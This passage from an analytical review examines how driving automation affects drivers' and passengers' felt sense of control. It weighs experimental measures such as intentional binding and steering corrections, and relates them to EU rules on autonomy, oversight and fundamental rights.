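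Binding appealed to automation researchers because it seemed to give a graded score without any mention of control. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), an autopilot study by Berberian and colleagues, points out that people can feel more or less in control of a machine. In many earlier tasks, participants were asked only whether they were in control.

### Does binding measure agency?

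Psychologists linked binding to agency because it seemed to require a voluntary action. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts that when Haggard and colleagues, who discovered the effect, used magnetic brain stimulation to trigger the movement, the interval seemed longer instead of shorter. However, a movement that someone else triggers is also unexpected, and predictability affects how people perceive time.

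*Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) tested the link in virtual reality. Participants either pressed a virtual button, kept still while a virtual hand pressed it, or watched the button go down by itself. When either hand pressed the button, they felt a touch on the finger. A tone followed, and they estimated the delay. Binding was just as strong with the virtual hand as with their own movement. But participants felt more agency when they pressed the button themselves in a follow-up experiment, according to a NeuroBanter blog post of the same title (2019). Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding most likely reflects how the brain links causes to effects in general.

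In the main experiment of *Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023), participants pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the press made a picture change colour. In the other, the picture had been changing colour all along, so it seemed it would have changed anyway. Participants felt responsible only for the change they had plainly caused, but binding did not differ between the conditions. This is also a problem for the causal account, because participants presumably perceived a cause in one condition and a coincidence in the other. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people compress the time between any events that seem to belong together.

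The strongest reply is *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024), which repeated the virtual-reality study in three experiments with 26 people each. In all three, participants estimated shorter delays after their own presses than after the fake hand's: 271 versus 335 ms, 315 versus 351 ms, and 378 versus 410 ms. Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding does depend on intention. They could not establish why their results differ from those of Suzuki and colleagues, but they suspect the hand-tracking equipment.

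But participants who pressed the button also felt their hands move, which did not happen in the fake-hand condition. Kong and colleagues avoided this difference in an experiment where a cue made each press predictable and an experimenter sometimes pushed the participant's finger down. They found substantial evidence that voluntary and passive presses produced the same interval estimates, and both produced shorter estimates than a purely visual event. Perhaps moving a finger shortens the perceived interval regardless of who moves it, which would fit both sets of results.

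*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies that used the clock procedure, supports the traditional view. It found a modest effect for action binding and a large one for outcome binding, and both were stronger for more voluntary actions. Outcome binding also depended on the delay, on which sense was involved and on whether the outcome was pleasant. However, pooling studies does not remove flaws that many of them share, such as passive movements that participants could not predict. Voluntary action probably contributes to binding, but so many other things do too that a change in binding alone is not good evidence of a change in felt control.

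Binding is also unreliable in practice. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, compared two ways of judging intervals online, typing an estimate and reproducing the interval with two key presses, and found different and often opposite patterns. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a finding that binding scores from the clock procedure and from interval estimation do not correlate.

Saad, Musolino and Hemmer (2020), in *Intentional binding*, found the usual binding effect on average in a group of 35 people, but for 20 of them the average shift for either the action or the outcome was in the opposite direction. Even if researchers can use binding to compare groups, a car could hardly use it to tell whether its driver feels in control.

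### How well binding and ratings agree

Evidence is mixed on whether intentional binding tracks people's explicit sense of agency. In *Intentional binding coincides with explicit sense of agency*, participants rated their agency and estimated the interval on every trial, and longer delays reduced both ratings and binding. People whose ratings were more sensitive to the outcome also tended to show more sensitive binding. By contrast, *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between binding and scores on an agency questionnaire (p = 0.41), in patients or in healthy participants. This is a weaker test, because a general questionnaire may be only weakly related to how someone feels about a particular key press. But Suzuki and colleagues and Gutzeit and colleagues both changed people's ratings without changing binding.

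Kong and colleagues warn against assuming that binding and ratings disagree because binding measures the immediate feeling of agency and ratings measure the judgement. Binding is an implicit measure because nobody asks the participant about control, but that does not mean it measures an implicit feeling. If researchers attribute every disagreement to two kinds of agency, no result could count against binding as a measure of agency.

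Binding also suits driving poorly because it requires a distinct action, a delay and a distinct result. A driver on a bend makes small adjustments continuously, and the car responds almost at once. Wen and colleagues warn that adding a delay would be unnatural and could greatly disturb driving. The measure might suit a function more like a key press, such as a tap on the indicator that starts an automatic lane change. Even then, the driver would have to keep judging times to a fraction of a second while watching the traffic.

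### Brain signals

Electrodes on the scalp can record brain activity without interrupting the driver. The brain responds briefly to the result of an action after about 100 ms (the N1) and again after about 300 ms (the P3), and both responses are smaller when people feel that they caused the result. Pagliari and colleagues cite studies in which the brain's responses to errors indicated poorer monitoring when people felt less agency. But each of these responses follows a single event, and during driving the responses would overlap.

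For continuous movement, Wen and colleagues consider the alpha-mu rhythm, at around 8 to 12 cycles per second, more promising. It weakens when people feel in control of what they are moving, but also when they prepare a movement or concentrate. A driver getting ready to brake for a child near the kerb might therefore show the same change without feeling any more in control. Researchers can hold these influences constant in a laboratory but not on a busy road, where muscle activity also adds noise to the signal.

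### Gaze, steering and small probe errors

Cars can already record where drivers look and how they steer. Wen and colleagues suggest using both as proxies for the sense of agency, because people pay more attention to things they can control and are more inclined to act when they feel in control. They cite a study in which drivers' gaze and steering became less closely correlated as the level of automation rose.

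But both behaviours have other causes. A driver may watch the road closely because she distrusts the car. She may also push hard on the wheel because the car is resisting her. In George and colleagues' study, more conflict over the steering was associated with lower ratings of how well the car understood the driver.

Wen and colleagues therefore propose having the system introduce a small error, such as turning the car slightly less than the driver's hand movement should turn it, and recording whether the driver corrects it. They expect a correction only if the driver still feels agency over the car and is monitoring what it does. One advantage is that the experimenter knows exactly when the error occurred and how large it was.

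The result could still be ambiguous. A driver might not correct the error because it was too small to feel, or because she expected lane centring to deal with it. Or she might correct it without feeling much control, because she has learned not to trust the system. Researchers could check whether the errors were too small to feel by introducing the same ones during manual driving. To tell the other explanations apart, they would have to ask her. A simulator is the obvious place to start, because deliberate steering errors would be hard to justify on public roads.

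Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, wrote that, to their knowledge, no method for estimating the sense of agency in real time yet existed. They suggest a partial substitute, based on an experiment in which 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick while software helped. The software combined the two commands:

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha \, a_{\text{robot}} + (1 - \alpha) \, a_{\text{user}}$$

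Here $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Their proxy is the angle between the user's command and the command the arm carries out. If the user pushes straight ahead and the software's command is directly left at the same speed, the angle is about 18 degrees when $\alpha$ is 0.25 and 45 degrees when it is 0.5. A larger angle should mean a larger mismatch between what the user expects and what she sees, and so, under the comparator model, less felt control.

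A computer can calculate this angle continuously, and could do something similar with steering. But if the user and the software want to go the same way, the angle is zero for any value of $\alpha$, even one that gives the software complete control. The proxy would also be undefined for a driver who has taken her hands off the wheel, because she is giving no command. Collier and colleagues did not have this problem because the arm moved only while the user was operating the joystick.

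### What a credible driving study would combine

Researchers who want to show that a new lane-centring system preserves felt control would first need to record how much force the driver and the motor each apply to the wheel throughout the drive. They could then compare felt control with actual control.

Researchers would also need ratings after short drives, with one question about control of the car's path and separate questions about trust and responsibility. During the same drives, they should take a measure that does not depend on what drivers report. Mariano et al. (2026) did this in virtual reality, collecting both ratings and binding estimates from 70 adults trial by trial. In a car, responses to small steering errors would probably be more practical to measure than binding.

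The choice of comparisons matters as much. Lane centring usually reduces the driver's influence while improving lane keeping, and good performance can itself raise felt control. The researchers should therefore vary influence and performance separately, for example by including a version that takes over as much of the steering but keeps to the lane less well. They should also state in advance what they will conclude if the measures disagree. If drivers report less control but correct the small errors as quickly as they do when driving manually, the study would show that they believe they have less control, but not that they have disengaged from driving.

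## How automation changes the sense of agency

Fernández Llorca and Gómez assume that people feel less in control as automation increases. Some experiments support this, but in others, including one they cite as evidence of the decline, felt control held steady or rose when a computer took over part of the task. Much of the disagreement arises because the computer took over different parts of the task in different experiments.

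### An autopilot with four settings

The usual evidence for a decline is the autopilot experiment in Berberian and colleagues' *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, each supervised a simulated aircraft on a navigation display. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the display circled it in red. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. After a delay, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

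Participants used four settings, in random order:

1. The participant chose the heading, entered it and engaged it.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
3. The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant engaged it.
4. The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

The computer also detected the conflict in all four settings, so even the first was not fully manual.

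After nine trials with a setting, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with each step towards full automation. After every trial, participants also estimated the delay before the message (the actual delay was 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms). The estimates grew with each step, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker intentional binding. However, the setting made no significant difference to the estimates at the 750 ms delay.

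The first three settings are the most useful to compare because in all of them the participant pressed the same button and then saw the message. Only the steps before the press differed, yet participants felt less control when the computer had chosen the heading, and less still when it had also entered it. So people seem to base their felt control partly on whether they chose the action themselves. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar result, in which participants felt the most agency when they had the most options and the least when they had only one.

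In three experiments, *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* found that people gave lower judgements of agency when something disrupted their selection of an action. A computer that chooses for people makes their task easier, so it might be expected to increase their sense of agency, but in the autopilot task any such benefit was apparently too small to make up for losing the choice.

The autopilot study has several weaknesses. In the fourth setting, participants did nothing, so a low rating was correct. Each setting had its own block of trials, so participants may have rated the four differently just because they noticed the change. The time estimates avoid this problem, but in the fourth setting participants timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of from their own button press. The study also had no passive press as a baseline.

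Berberian and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.84 between the time estimates and the ratings, but they calculated each person's correlation from only four points, one per setting. Any two measures that change steadily across four settings will correlate strongly. They also do not report whether the computer resolved more conflicts than the participants did, so the study cannot show how people feel when automation visibly improves the result.

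### More felt control with fewer obeyed commands

Automation improved performance in a simple computer game. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students steered a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. Each tap on the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half of the 60 trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away. The students knew only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control.

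After each trial, the students rated from 1 to 9 how much the dot had been under their control. With a delay of 400 or 700 ms, they gave higher ratings when the computer was helping, although it ignored 43.5% of their commands at 400 ms and 50.4% at 700 ms. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was already on course.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the students expected to reach the goal if they were in control, so when they reached it, they concluded that they had been in control. This reasoning is invalid, because something else could have brought the dot to the square. But a person who does not know they are being helped has little reason to doubt that conclusion.

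With a delay of only 100 ms, the help did not change felt control. Wen and colleagues think this is because the students could easily match the dot's turns to their key presses, so they relied less on how well they were doing to judge their control. This would fit cue integration. But the help also did not significantly improve performance at this delay, so the students may have had no extra success to take credit for. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

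Cars respond to steering quickly, so the 100 ms result is probably the most relevant to driving. It does not suggest that hidden corrections will increase a driver's felt control, or that they will reduce it, since the computer ignored 31.5% of the students' commands without lowering their ratings.

In a statistical model, the help had no direct effect on felt control (a coefficient of 0.00) and a small indirect effect through better performance (0.13). Wen and colleagues point out that the model cannot establish cause and effect, because they measured both performance and felt control without manipulating either.

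In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had participants move a dot past obstacles to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success. Participants therefore did almost the same things in successful and failed trials, but they reported more control after a success. The outcome must have changed their judgement of actions they had already completed.

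Felt control depends on more than performance. In the dot game, students with a 400 ms delay and help did about as well as, or better than, students with a 100 ms delay and no help, but felt less in control.

A driver usually knows that her lane-centring system is on, whereas these students did not know about the help. According to a 2019 review by Wen and colleagues, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) replicated the result with participants who knew about the assistance. These participants still felt more in control. So people can take credit for a computer's contribution even when they know about it, at least when the response is slow enough to obscure who did what.

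### From manual control to full automation in small steps

These studies compared help with no help, so they could not show whether felt control keeps rising as help increases. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, tested this in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a white bar that moved unpredictably from side to side and changed in width. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. In effect, it displayed a weighted average of two positions:

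$$x_{\text{shown}} = a \, x_{\text{target}} + (1 - a) \, x_{\text{joystick}}$$

Here $a$ is the level of automation, $x_{\text{target}}$ is the centre of the bar and $x_{\text{joystick}}$ is where the joystick alone would have put the cursor. If a participant's own tracking is 60 pixels off, the cursor appears about 40 pixels off at 33% automation, 6 pixels off at 90% and 3 pixels off at 95%. At 100%, it stays on the centre whatever she does. Negative automation made the errors larger, so at −33% the same cursor would appear about 80 pixels off.

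After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt and how well they had done. The table compares these ratings with those for fully manual control.

| Automation | Felt control | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
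| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower (in both experiments) | Higher |

Felt control was higher when the computer removed 33% of the error than under manual control, and it dropped below the manual level only when the computer removed at least 95%. Fernández Llorca and Gómez nevertheless cite this study as evidence that felt control declines steadily as automation increases. The result at 100% supports what they expect of passengers, who do no steering, but the study does not support a decline between manual control and 90% automation.

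Only the 33% level of automation gave a sense of agency significantly above manual driving, so Ueda and colleagues' own summary, that increasing automation gave a boost that began to reverse above 90%, is also a little too simple. The safest reading is that they found no clear difference from manual driving between 66% and 90%. Felt control may still have differed at those levels, since an experiment with 30 people can miss small effects.

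Ueda and colleagues explain the drop by a growing gap between how well participants expected to track the bar and how well they appeared to do it. With a little help, people can believe that they are simply performing well. When the cursor stays almost perfectly centred despite their clumsy joystick movements, they can no longer credit themselves with the result. Their ratings of control at 100% did not differ significantly from those at −66%, where they were moving the cursor but the computer magnified their errors by two-thirds.

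Several features of the set-up probably kept felt control high. The experimenters did not tell participants about the automation. They hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so nobody would see it start moving without them. They also made the cursor disappear if a participant stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so everyone kept using the joystick even when it did nothing. The cursor was visible for only 11.6 seconds per trial, whereas a driver on a motorway has much longer to notice that the car stays in its lane when she relaxes her grip.

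The 90% threshold may also depend on the machine. Ueda and colleagues suggest that the operator of a tanker, which responds slowly, might still feel in control at even higher levels of automation, because it is hard to predict exactly what each movement of the controls will do. By the same reasoning, the threshold might be lower in a car that responds immediately.

### Steering a simulated car

The evidence from driving is thinner. The drop in felt control with occasional lane corrections, which Wen and colleagues report in their 2019 review, comes from work by Yun, Wen and others. In *Investigating the Relationship between Assisted Driver's SoA and EEG*, they had ten people keep a simulated car in the centre of its lane at a fixed 60 km/h. In one condition, the participants steered alone. In another, a program intervened when the car moved away from the centre, and in a third, the program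 did all the steering and the participants' movements had no effect. The participants knew only that their steering might sometimes not work well.

On average, the ten participants felt less control with both kinds of automation than when steering alone. But five of them rated fully automated steering about the same as manual steering. Yun and colleagues think these five probably did not notice that the program had taken over. Since the program steered towards the centre of the lane, as they were trying to do, they may have paid more attention to that result than to how the car responded to each movement.

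A smaller study by the same group had a similar result. In *Investigating the relationship between driver's sense of agency and EEG*, Yun, Wen and colleagues tested five men, who gave average ratings of 5.07 out of 7 for manual steering, 3.79 for automated steering and 3.31 for manual steering with a 300 ms delay. Only the drop from manual to delayed steering was statistically significant. Ratings for automated steering varied about twice as much as those for manual steering. One participant, who had no driving licence, gave manual and automated steering the same average rating.

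These studies had too few participants to show how common such reactions are, but they do show that the average sense of agency can decline while some people still feel fully in control of a car that is not responding to their input. Such a driver would be much more mistaken about her role than one who notices the automation and feels less in control.

Occasional corrections lowered felt control in the simulator, but continuous corrections did not in Ueda and colleagues' task. One likely reason is that the simulator's program intervened only when the car strayed, so its help came in noticeable bursts. Ueda and colleagues' program reduced every error by the same proportion, so its help never started or stopped.

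Drivers' comments in the 2026 simulator study by George and colleagues fit this explanation. They said they felt less control when the car resisted their steering or seemed to have a different goal, and more when it gently guided the wheel in the direction they intended. Help with speed may affect felt control differently from help with steering. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) found that help with slowing down eased the trade-off between felt control and driving performance.

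### Sharing control with a robot arm

The decline was much clearer in the robot-arm experiment by Collier and colleagues. They set the robot's share of control at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 while participants guided the arm towards objects. Participants then rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". Ratings on all four fell as the robot's share rose. Most of the fall came between 0.25 and 0.75, since ratings did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1.

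Performance improved at the same time, because the arm took a shorter path to the object. Across all trials, higher felt control went with longer, less efficient paths (a correlation of 0.52). The robot's share affected both the path and the ratings, which would produce a correlation even if neither influenced the other, so this result does not show that doing well makes people feel less in control.

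Collier and colleagues combined the participant's and the robot's commands as a weighted average, almost the same method Ueda and colleagues used. Yet felt control was clearly lower than under manual control when the robot had half the control, while in the cursor task it was no lower even when the automation had 90%. This may be partly because Collier and colleagues had told participants how the assistance worked and asked them to judge which of two trials had more of it, so participants were looking for the assistance. Most could detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the robot's share of control.

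Second, the robot could move toward the object the user wanted but take a different path. It always headed straight for the goal, so a user who preferred to approach from the side would see the arm move in a direction she had not chosen. In the cursor task, the right place for the cursor at every moment was the centre of the bar, so the computer and the participant always had the same target.

Physical help from a robot can also reduce felt control. In *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks*, a robot helped people learn to control a swinging pendulum. Participants felt less agency with every form of help, with no significant difference between force applied to the pendulum's ball and force applied to the end of the robot's arm.

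Collier and colleagues also let participants set the robot's share with a dial. The average setting was about 0.5 in 53.6% of trials, but the dial started at 0.5 and participants often left it there, so this figure is weak evidence of what they wanted. The average was about 1 in 20.3% of trials. Participants chose fully manual control, the setting that gave them the most felt control, in only 4.7%.

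### Handing over the whole task

None of these experiments had the computer do the whole task and then hand it back partway through a trial, as a Level 3 car may do. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) studied such handovers with 33 people in a driving simulator. It examined their sense of agency together with how much danger they perceived, how much they trusted the car and whether they agreed with its decisions to hand over control.

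Asking drivers whether they agreed with a handover is useful because a handover involves a decision as well as a change in who steers. A driver who gets the wheel back when she did not want it gains actual control, but the car determined when she got it. Studies that measure only how much control she felt while steering would miss this.

Drivers of cars already on the road describe the same problem. In the interview study *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), some users of semi-autonomous cars found the handovers predictable. Others found them frightening, and one imagined a car handing back control to an inattentive driver who could then "theoretically drive off a cliff". Another described having to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show the car that someone was there, while knowing that a flinch could switch the system off and unintentionally give the driver full control.

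### Decisions, execution and errors

The main experiments differ both in what the computer took over and in what participants knew about it.

| Task | What the computer took over | What participants knew | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | The decision, then its execution | They could see what they no longer did | Fell at each step |
| Dot game | Wrong commands only | Not told of the help | Rose if the dot responded slowly |
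| Cursor tracking | 33% to 100% of the error | Not told of the help | Rose at 33%, fell at 95% and above |
| Simulated car | Corrections, or all steering | Told that steering might not work well | Fell on average |
| Robot arm | 0% to 100% of the direction | Told how the help worked | Fell |

Whether participants knew about the help does not fully explain why felt control rose or fell. It rose in the two tasks where participants were unaware of the help, but Inoue and colleagues found a rise even when participants knew. In the cursor task, felt control fell at 95% although nobody had told participants about the automation. Knowing about the help probably makes it easier to notice what the computer is doing.

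Felt control depended more on which part of the task the computer took over. People felt less control when the computer made the decision, even if they still carried it out, as in the autopilot task. Wen and colleagues describe a related result from experiments with pairs of people, in which one decided and the other followed. Both felt a strong sense of agency when they had the same intention, but only the one who decided felt it when their intentions conflicted. This suggests that losing a decision reduces a person's sense of agency less if they would have made the same one.

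When the computer took over the execution, felt control depended on how much the person could still contribute. Wen and colleagues describe a remotely operated construction machine that blended the operator's movements with an ideal path. This blending kept the machine's movements close to the operator's own, and it improved performance while keeping felt control near the manual level. When the machine instead helped by moving towards the goal, it still served the operator's purpose, but its movements no longer stayed close to the operator's and felt control dropped sharply.

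People could feel more in control when the computer only corrected their errors, because the result improved while they continued to act. In the simulated car, however, drivers felt less in control even though the program intervened only when they strayed. Correcting errors therefore seems to preserve felt control only if people can't easily tell the corrections from their own actions, or if they are pleased enough with the result to take credit for it.

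Felt control tends to fall when automation makes a person's decisions for her, noticeably moves things in ways she did not intend, or leaves her almost no influence. It can hold steady or rise when automation improves the results of the actions she still performs, so the premise that felt control falls as automation rises is too broad. The evidence for even this narrower claim is mostly ratings from small groups, and only a few of the experiments involved driving.

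### Why the percentages do not translate into SAE levels

Ueda and colleagues' results don't show at which SAE level drivers would lose felt control, for example that they would keep it up to Level 2 and lose it from Level 3. A percentage in the cursor task is the share of one kind of error that the computer removes, while an SAE level describes which parts of the driving a system performs and what the human still has to do.

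For example, one lane-centring system might correct a third of the driver's steering error and another nearly all of it. Both are at Level 2 if they also control speed and require the driver to supervise. But a Level 0 lane-keeping system may do almost all the steering for one second. Felt control could therefore differ more between two cars at the same level than between cars at different levels.

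A Level 3, 4 or 5 system does 100% of the steering while it is driving, so the percentage of steering automated does not distinguish these levels. They differ in whether a human must take over on request and in where the system can drive, and the laboratory tasks tested neither. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that felt control keeps falling from Level 3 to Level 5.

These experiments do support the expectation that a passenger will feel little control over the steering, although even here the participants' situation was only roughly like a passenger's. In the cursor task, participants were still moving a joystick at 100% automation. The people who watched the autopilot are more like passengers, but they also did the task themselves in earlier or later blocks of trials, so they could compare watching with doing, which a passenger who has never driven cannot do.

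Felt control can also change while the level of automation stays the same. *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared three ways of showing information on an augmented-reality head-up display, which overlays graphics on the driver's view of the road. The version that gave drivers small tasks increased their sense of agency and engagement, although the car was still driving itself.

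## Human autonomy and fundamental rights

A display that gives a driver small tasks can make her feel more involved without letting her decide anything she could not decide before. Fernández Llorca and Gómez link agency to autonomy, which might suggest that the display also makes her more autonomous, but whether it does depends on what autonomy requires.

### What autonomy requires

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for people to make their own decisions and act on them, but several conditions recur in their work. One is competence, the ability to understand a situation, weigh the options and carry out a choice. Even an intelligent passenger is less able to decide about her journey if she does not know that she can change the destination mid-trip.

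An autonomous choice must also reflect the person's own values. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences. On this view, a man who hates motorway driving and, after thinking it over, lets the car drive is acting autonomously. He may not be if he lets it drive only because of repeated prompts on the screen.

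Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but has no choices that matter much. Passengers on a driverless shuttle are in a milder version of his position during the ride if they can adjust the cabin lighting but can't choose where to get off.

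Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) adds freedom from domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never uses it. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. A taxi company that can reroute any rider for any reason has a little of this power, unless the law or competition restrains it.

None of these conditions is a feeling of control. Paul Benson comes closer in *Free Agency and Self-Worth* (1994), arguing that people need a sense of their own competence to answer for what they do. His example is the film *Gaslight*, in which a man convinces his wife that she is losing her mind. She can still reason, but she no longer trusts herself to act on her reasoning. This sense of competence is a general attitude to oneself, though, and is much broader than the feeling of having turned the wheel.

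### What the EU expert group asked for

The requirement for "human agency and oversight" comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed. In its 2019 guidelines, the group writes that AI systems should support "human autonomy and decision-making", partly by "supporting the user's agency". The research project PANELFIT reproduces this passage in *Human agency and oversight*.

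The guidelines treat agency as an ability. Users should be able to make informed decisions about an AI system, with enough knowledge to understand it and, where possible, the means to challenge it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez take the requirement from these guidelines but the definition of agency from Moore, who defines it as a feeling, so the word changes meaning partway through their argument. A car that truthfully told its passenger why it was taking a detour, and let her refuse, would meet much of the guidelines' requirement even if she didn't feel in control.

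The group's 2020 assessment list turns the guidelines into questions for developers. Under human agency, developers must consider whether people could mistake the system for a human, rely on it too much, become attached to it or let it manipulate them. Under oversight, the list covers training for the people who supervise the system and a stop button or other safe way to abort an operation. The list has no question about whether users feel in control. Fernández Llorca and Gómez think people in a car could confuse human and machine only when someone is driving it remotely.

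The guidelines distinguish three forms of oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system while it works, and a human "in command" decides whether, when and how to use it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez place assisted drivers in the loop and backup drivers on the loop. For passengers, however, they replace "in command" with "out of the loop", a term from engineering. This term describes a passenger's part in the driving well enough, but she could still be in command of the trip.

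### The Charter in a car

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. It affects carmakers mostly through the rules those bodies write. Five of its articles seem most relevant.

| Article | What it protects | What it could mean in a car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human dignity | In an unavoidable crash, the software does not rank people by age, sex or disability |
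| 3 | Physical and mental integrity | Protection from injury, and perhaps from avoidable terror |
| 6 | Liberty and security | A passenger can stop the car and get out |
| 7 | Private and family life | Limits on cabin cameras and trip histories |
| 26 | Independence and inclusion of people with disabilities | A blind passenger can use every control that a sighted one can |

EU law already requires some of this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, forbids software from weighting lives by personal characteristics or prioritising the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside.

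Two rights can conflict under the same regulation. If a vehicle's safety plan includes a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras that show the operator the cabin. Those cameras may help a passenger who has collapsed, but they also film every other passenger.

Articles 6 and 26 offer less protection than they seem to. Liberty in Article 6 mainly means freedom from detention, so a car that carries a passenger a few minutes past their stop would probably not infringe it. In *Glatzel* (2014), the German authorities had refused a man a licence for medium-sized lorries because of poor sight in one eye. The EU's Court of Justice held that Article 26 does not by itself give individuals an enforceable right, so a blind woman could not rely on it alone to demand an accessible robotaxi.

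Felt control is most plausibly relevant under Article 3, since a passenger who is terrified because she cannot influence the car might suffer mental harm. A court would presumably want evidence of the harm, and a low rating on an agency questionnaire would not be enough.

### Does less felt control mean less autonomy?

To get from the feeling to the right, Fernández Llorca and Gómez need something like this argument:

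1. Automation weakens people's felt control over driving.
2. A person who feels less control over an activity is less autonomous in it.
3. So automation makes people less autonomous when they travel.
4. Fundamental rights protect autonomy.
5. So weak felt control is a matter of fundamental rights, and designers should strengthen it.

The cursor-tracking experiments suggest that the first premise holds for some kinds of automation but not others. The fourth is roughly right. The Charter has no article on autonomy, but in *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002) the European Court of Human Rights treated personal autonomy as an important principle behind the right to private life. The second premise is the weak one, as a few cases show.

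If a blind woman has always relied on her sister to drive her to work, a driverless taxi service could let her travel when she likes, without planning her week around her sister's. She would have more options and depend less on another person, so she would be more autonomous, even though she would still have no felt control over the steering. She could lose what she had gained, again with no change in felt control, if the only way to request a stop were an unmarked spot on a touchscreen, or if the company left her district without notice.

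Suppose a passenger is content with her taxi ride each morning. The taxi announces every turn, and she feels in charge of the trip. The ride takes 14 minutes, 3 minutes longer than it would if the route avoided a shopping centre whose owner pays the taxi company for the traffic. Over 220 working days, she loses 11 hours so that someone else can profit, and she would object if she knew.

Suppose instead that the company had told her about the arrangement and offered a lower fare, and she had accepted. The route and her feeling of being in charge would be the same, but the decision would be hers because she would have known about the arrangement and been able to refuse it.

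A real case from May 2026 is harder to classify. Elliot Slade and his fiancé were riding in a Waymo robotaxi on Highway 101 near San Francisco when it drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Highway patrol officers chased the robotaxi in their car, shouting "Stop Waymo". It eventually took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade said they had feared for their lives. He took an Uber home and had ridden in a Waymo only once more when the report was published.

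Seven such cases occurred on Bay Area roads in a single day that month, according to records. Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars and restricted its use of freeways while it worked on the problem.

ABC7 Los Angeles does not mention whether Slade tried to stop the car from inside. If he had no working way to do so, he lacked an important option. If he had one but was too frightened to look for it, or assumed it would do nothing, feeling that he had no control may have kept him from using the control he had.

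Felt control may help people exercise their autonomy, even though it is not part of autonomy. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of passengers the same working controls, making one group feel more in control, and counting how many people in each group object when the car goes the wrong way. The group that feels more in control might not object more often, because passengers who feel in charge have less reason to check the route.

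### At which layer autonomy lies

The blind woman's gain and the content passenger's loss both occur at the strategic layer, which covers destinations and routes. Fernández Llorca and Gómez also place the ability to stop safely at any time in this layer. That seems right, because someone who cannot end a journey has only partly chosen it.

Tactical decisions matter less often, but a passenger with a back injury may want the car to take speed bumps slowly, and a woman in labour may want it to overtake. Each manoeuvre serves a purpose that matters to the passenger and that the software cannot infer. Operational examples are harder to think of, because few people apart from those who enjoy steering have views about how many degrees the wheel should turn.

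This suggests that a passenger can give up nearly all control over the driving and lose little autonomy, provided that she still makes the strategic decisions. EU law does not guarantee that she will. The European Commission's regulation excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints from the driving task that the system takes over, but it does not reserve that choice for the passenger. It lists selecting or modifying the itinerary "for the users" among the things an operator may do, on board or remotely. Its rules on interaction with occupants include no right to change the route.

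This leaves passengers on a fixed-line shuttle no worse off than on a bus, but it means that vehicle law does not protect a taxi passenger who is content. Consumer law might help her if the company had misled her about the route.

The right to stop is better protected. Occupants must be able to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the system slows down and stops in the safest possible place. They must also be able to get out once the vehicle has stopped in an emergency. Occupants only make the request, and the system decides where to stop. In a case like Slade's, this arrangement could be reasonable or useless, depending on whether the software still recognised a safe place.

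### Meaningful human control

If autonomy depends so little on felt control, designers might do better to ask who actually controls the car and for what reasons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people thought a soldier had too little control if he only pressed a button when a machine prompted him.

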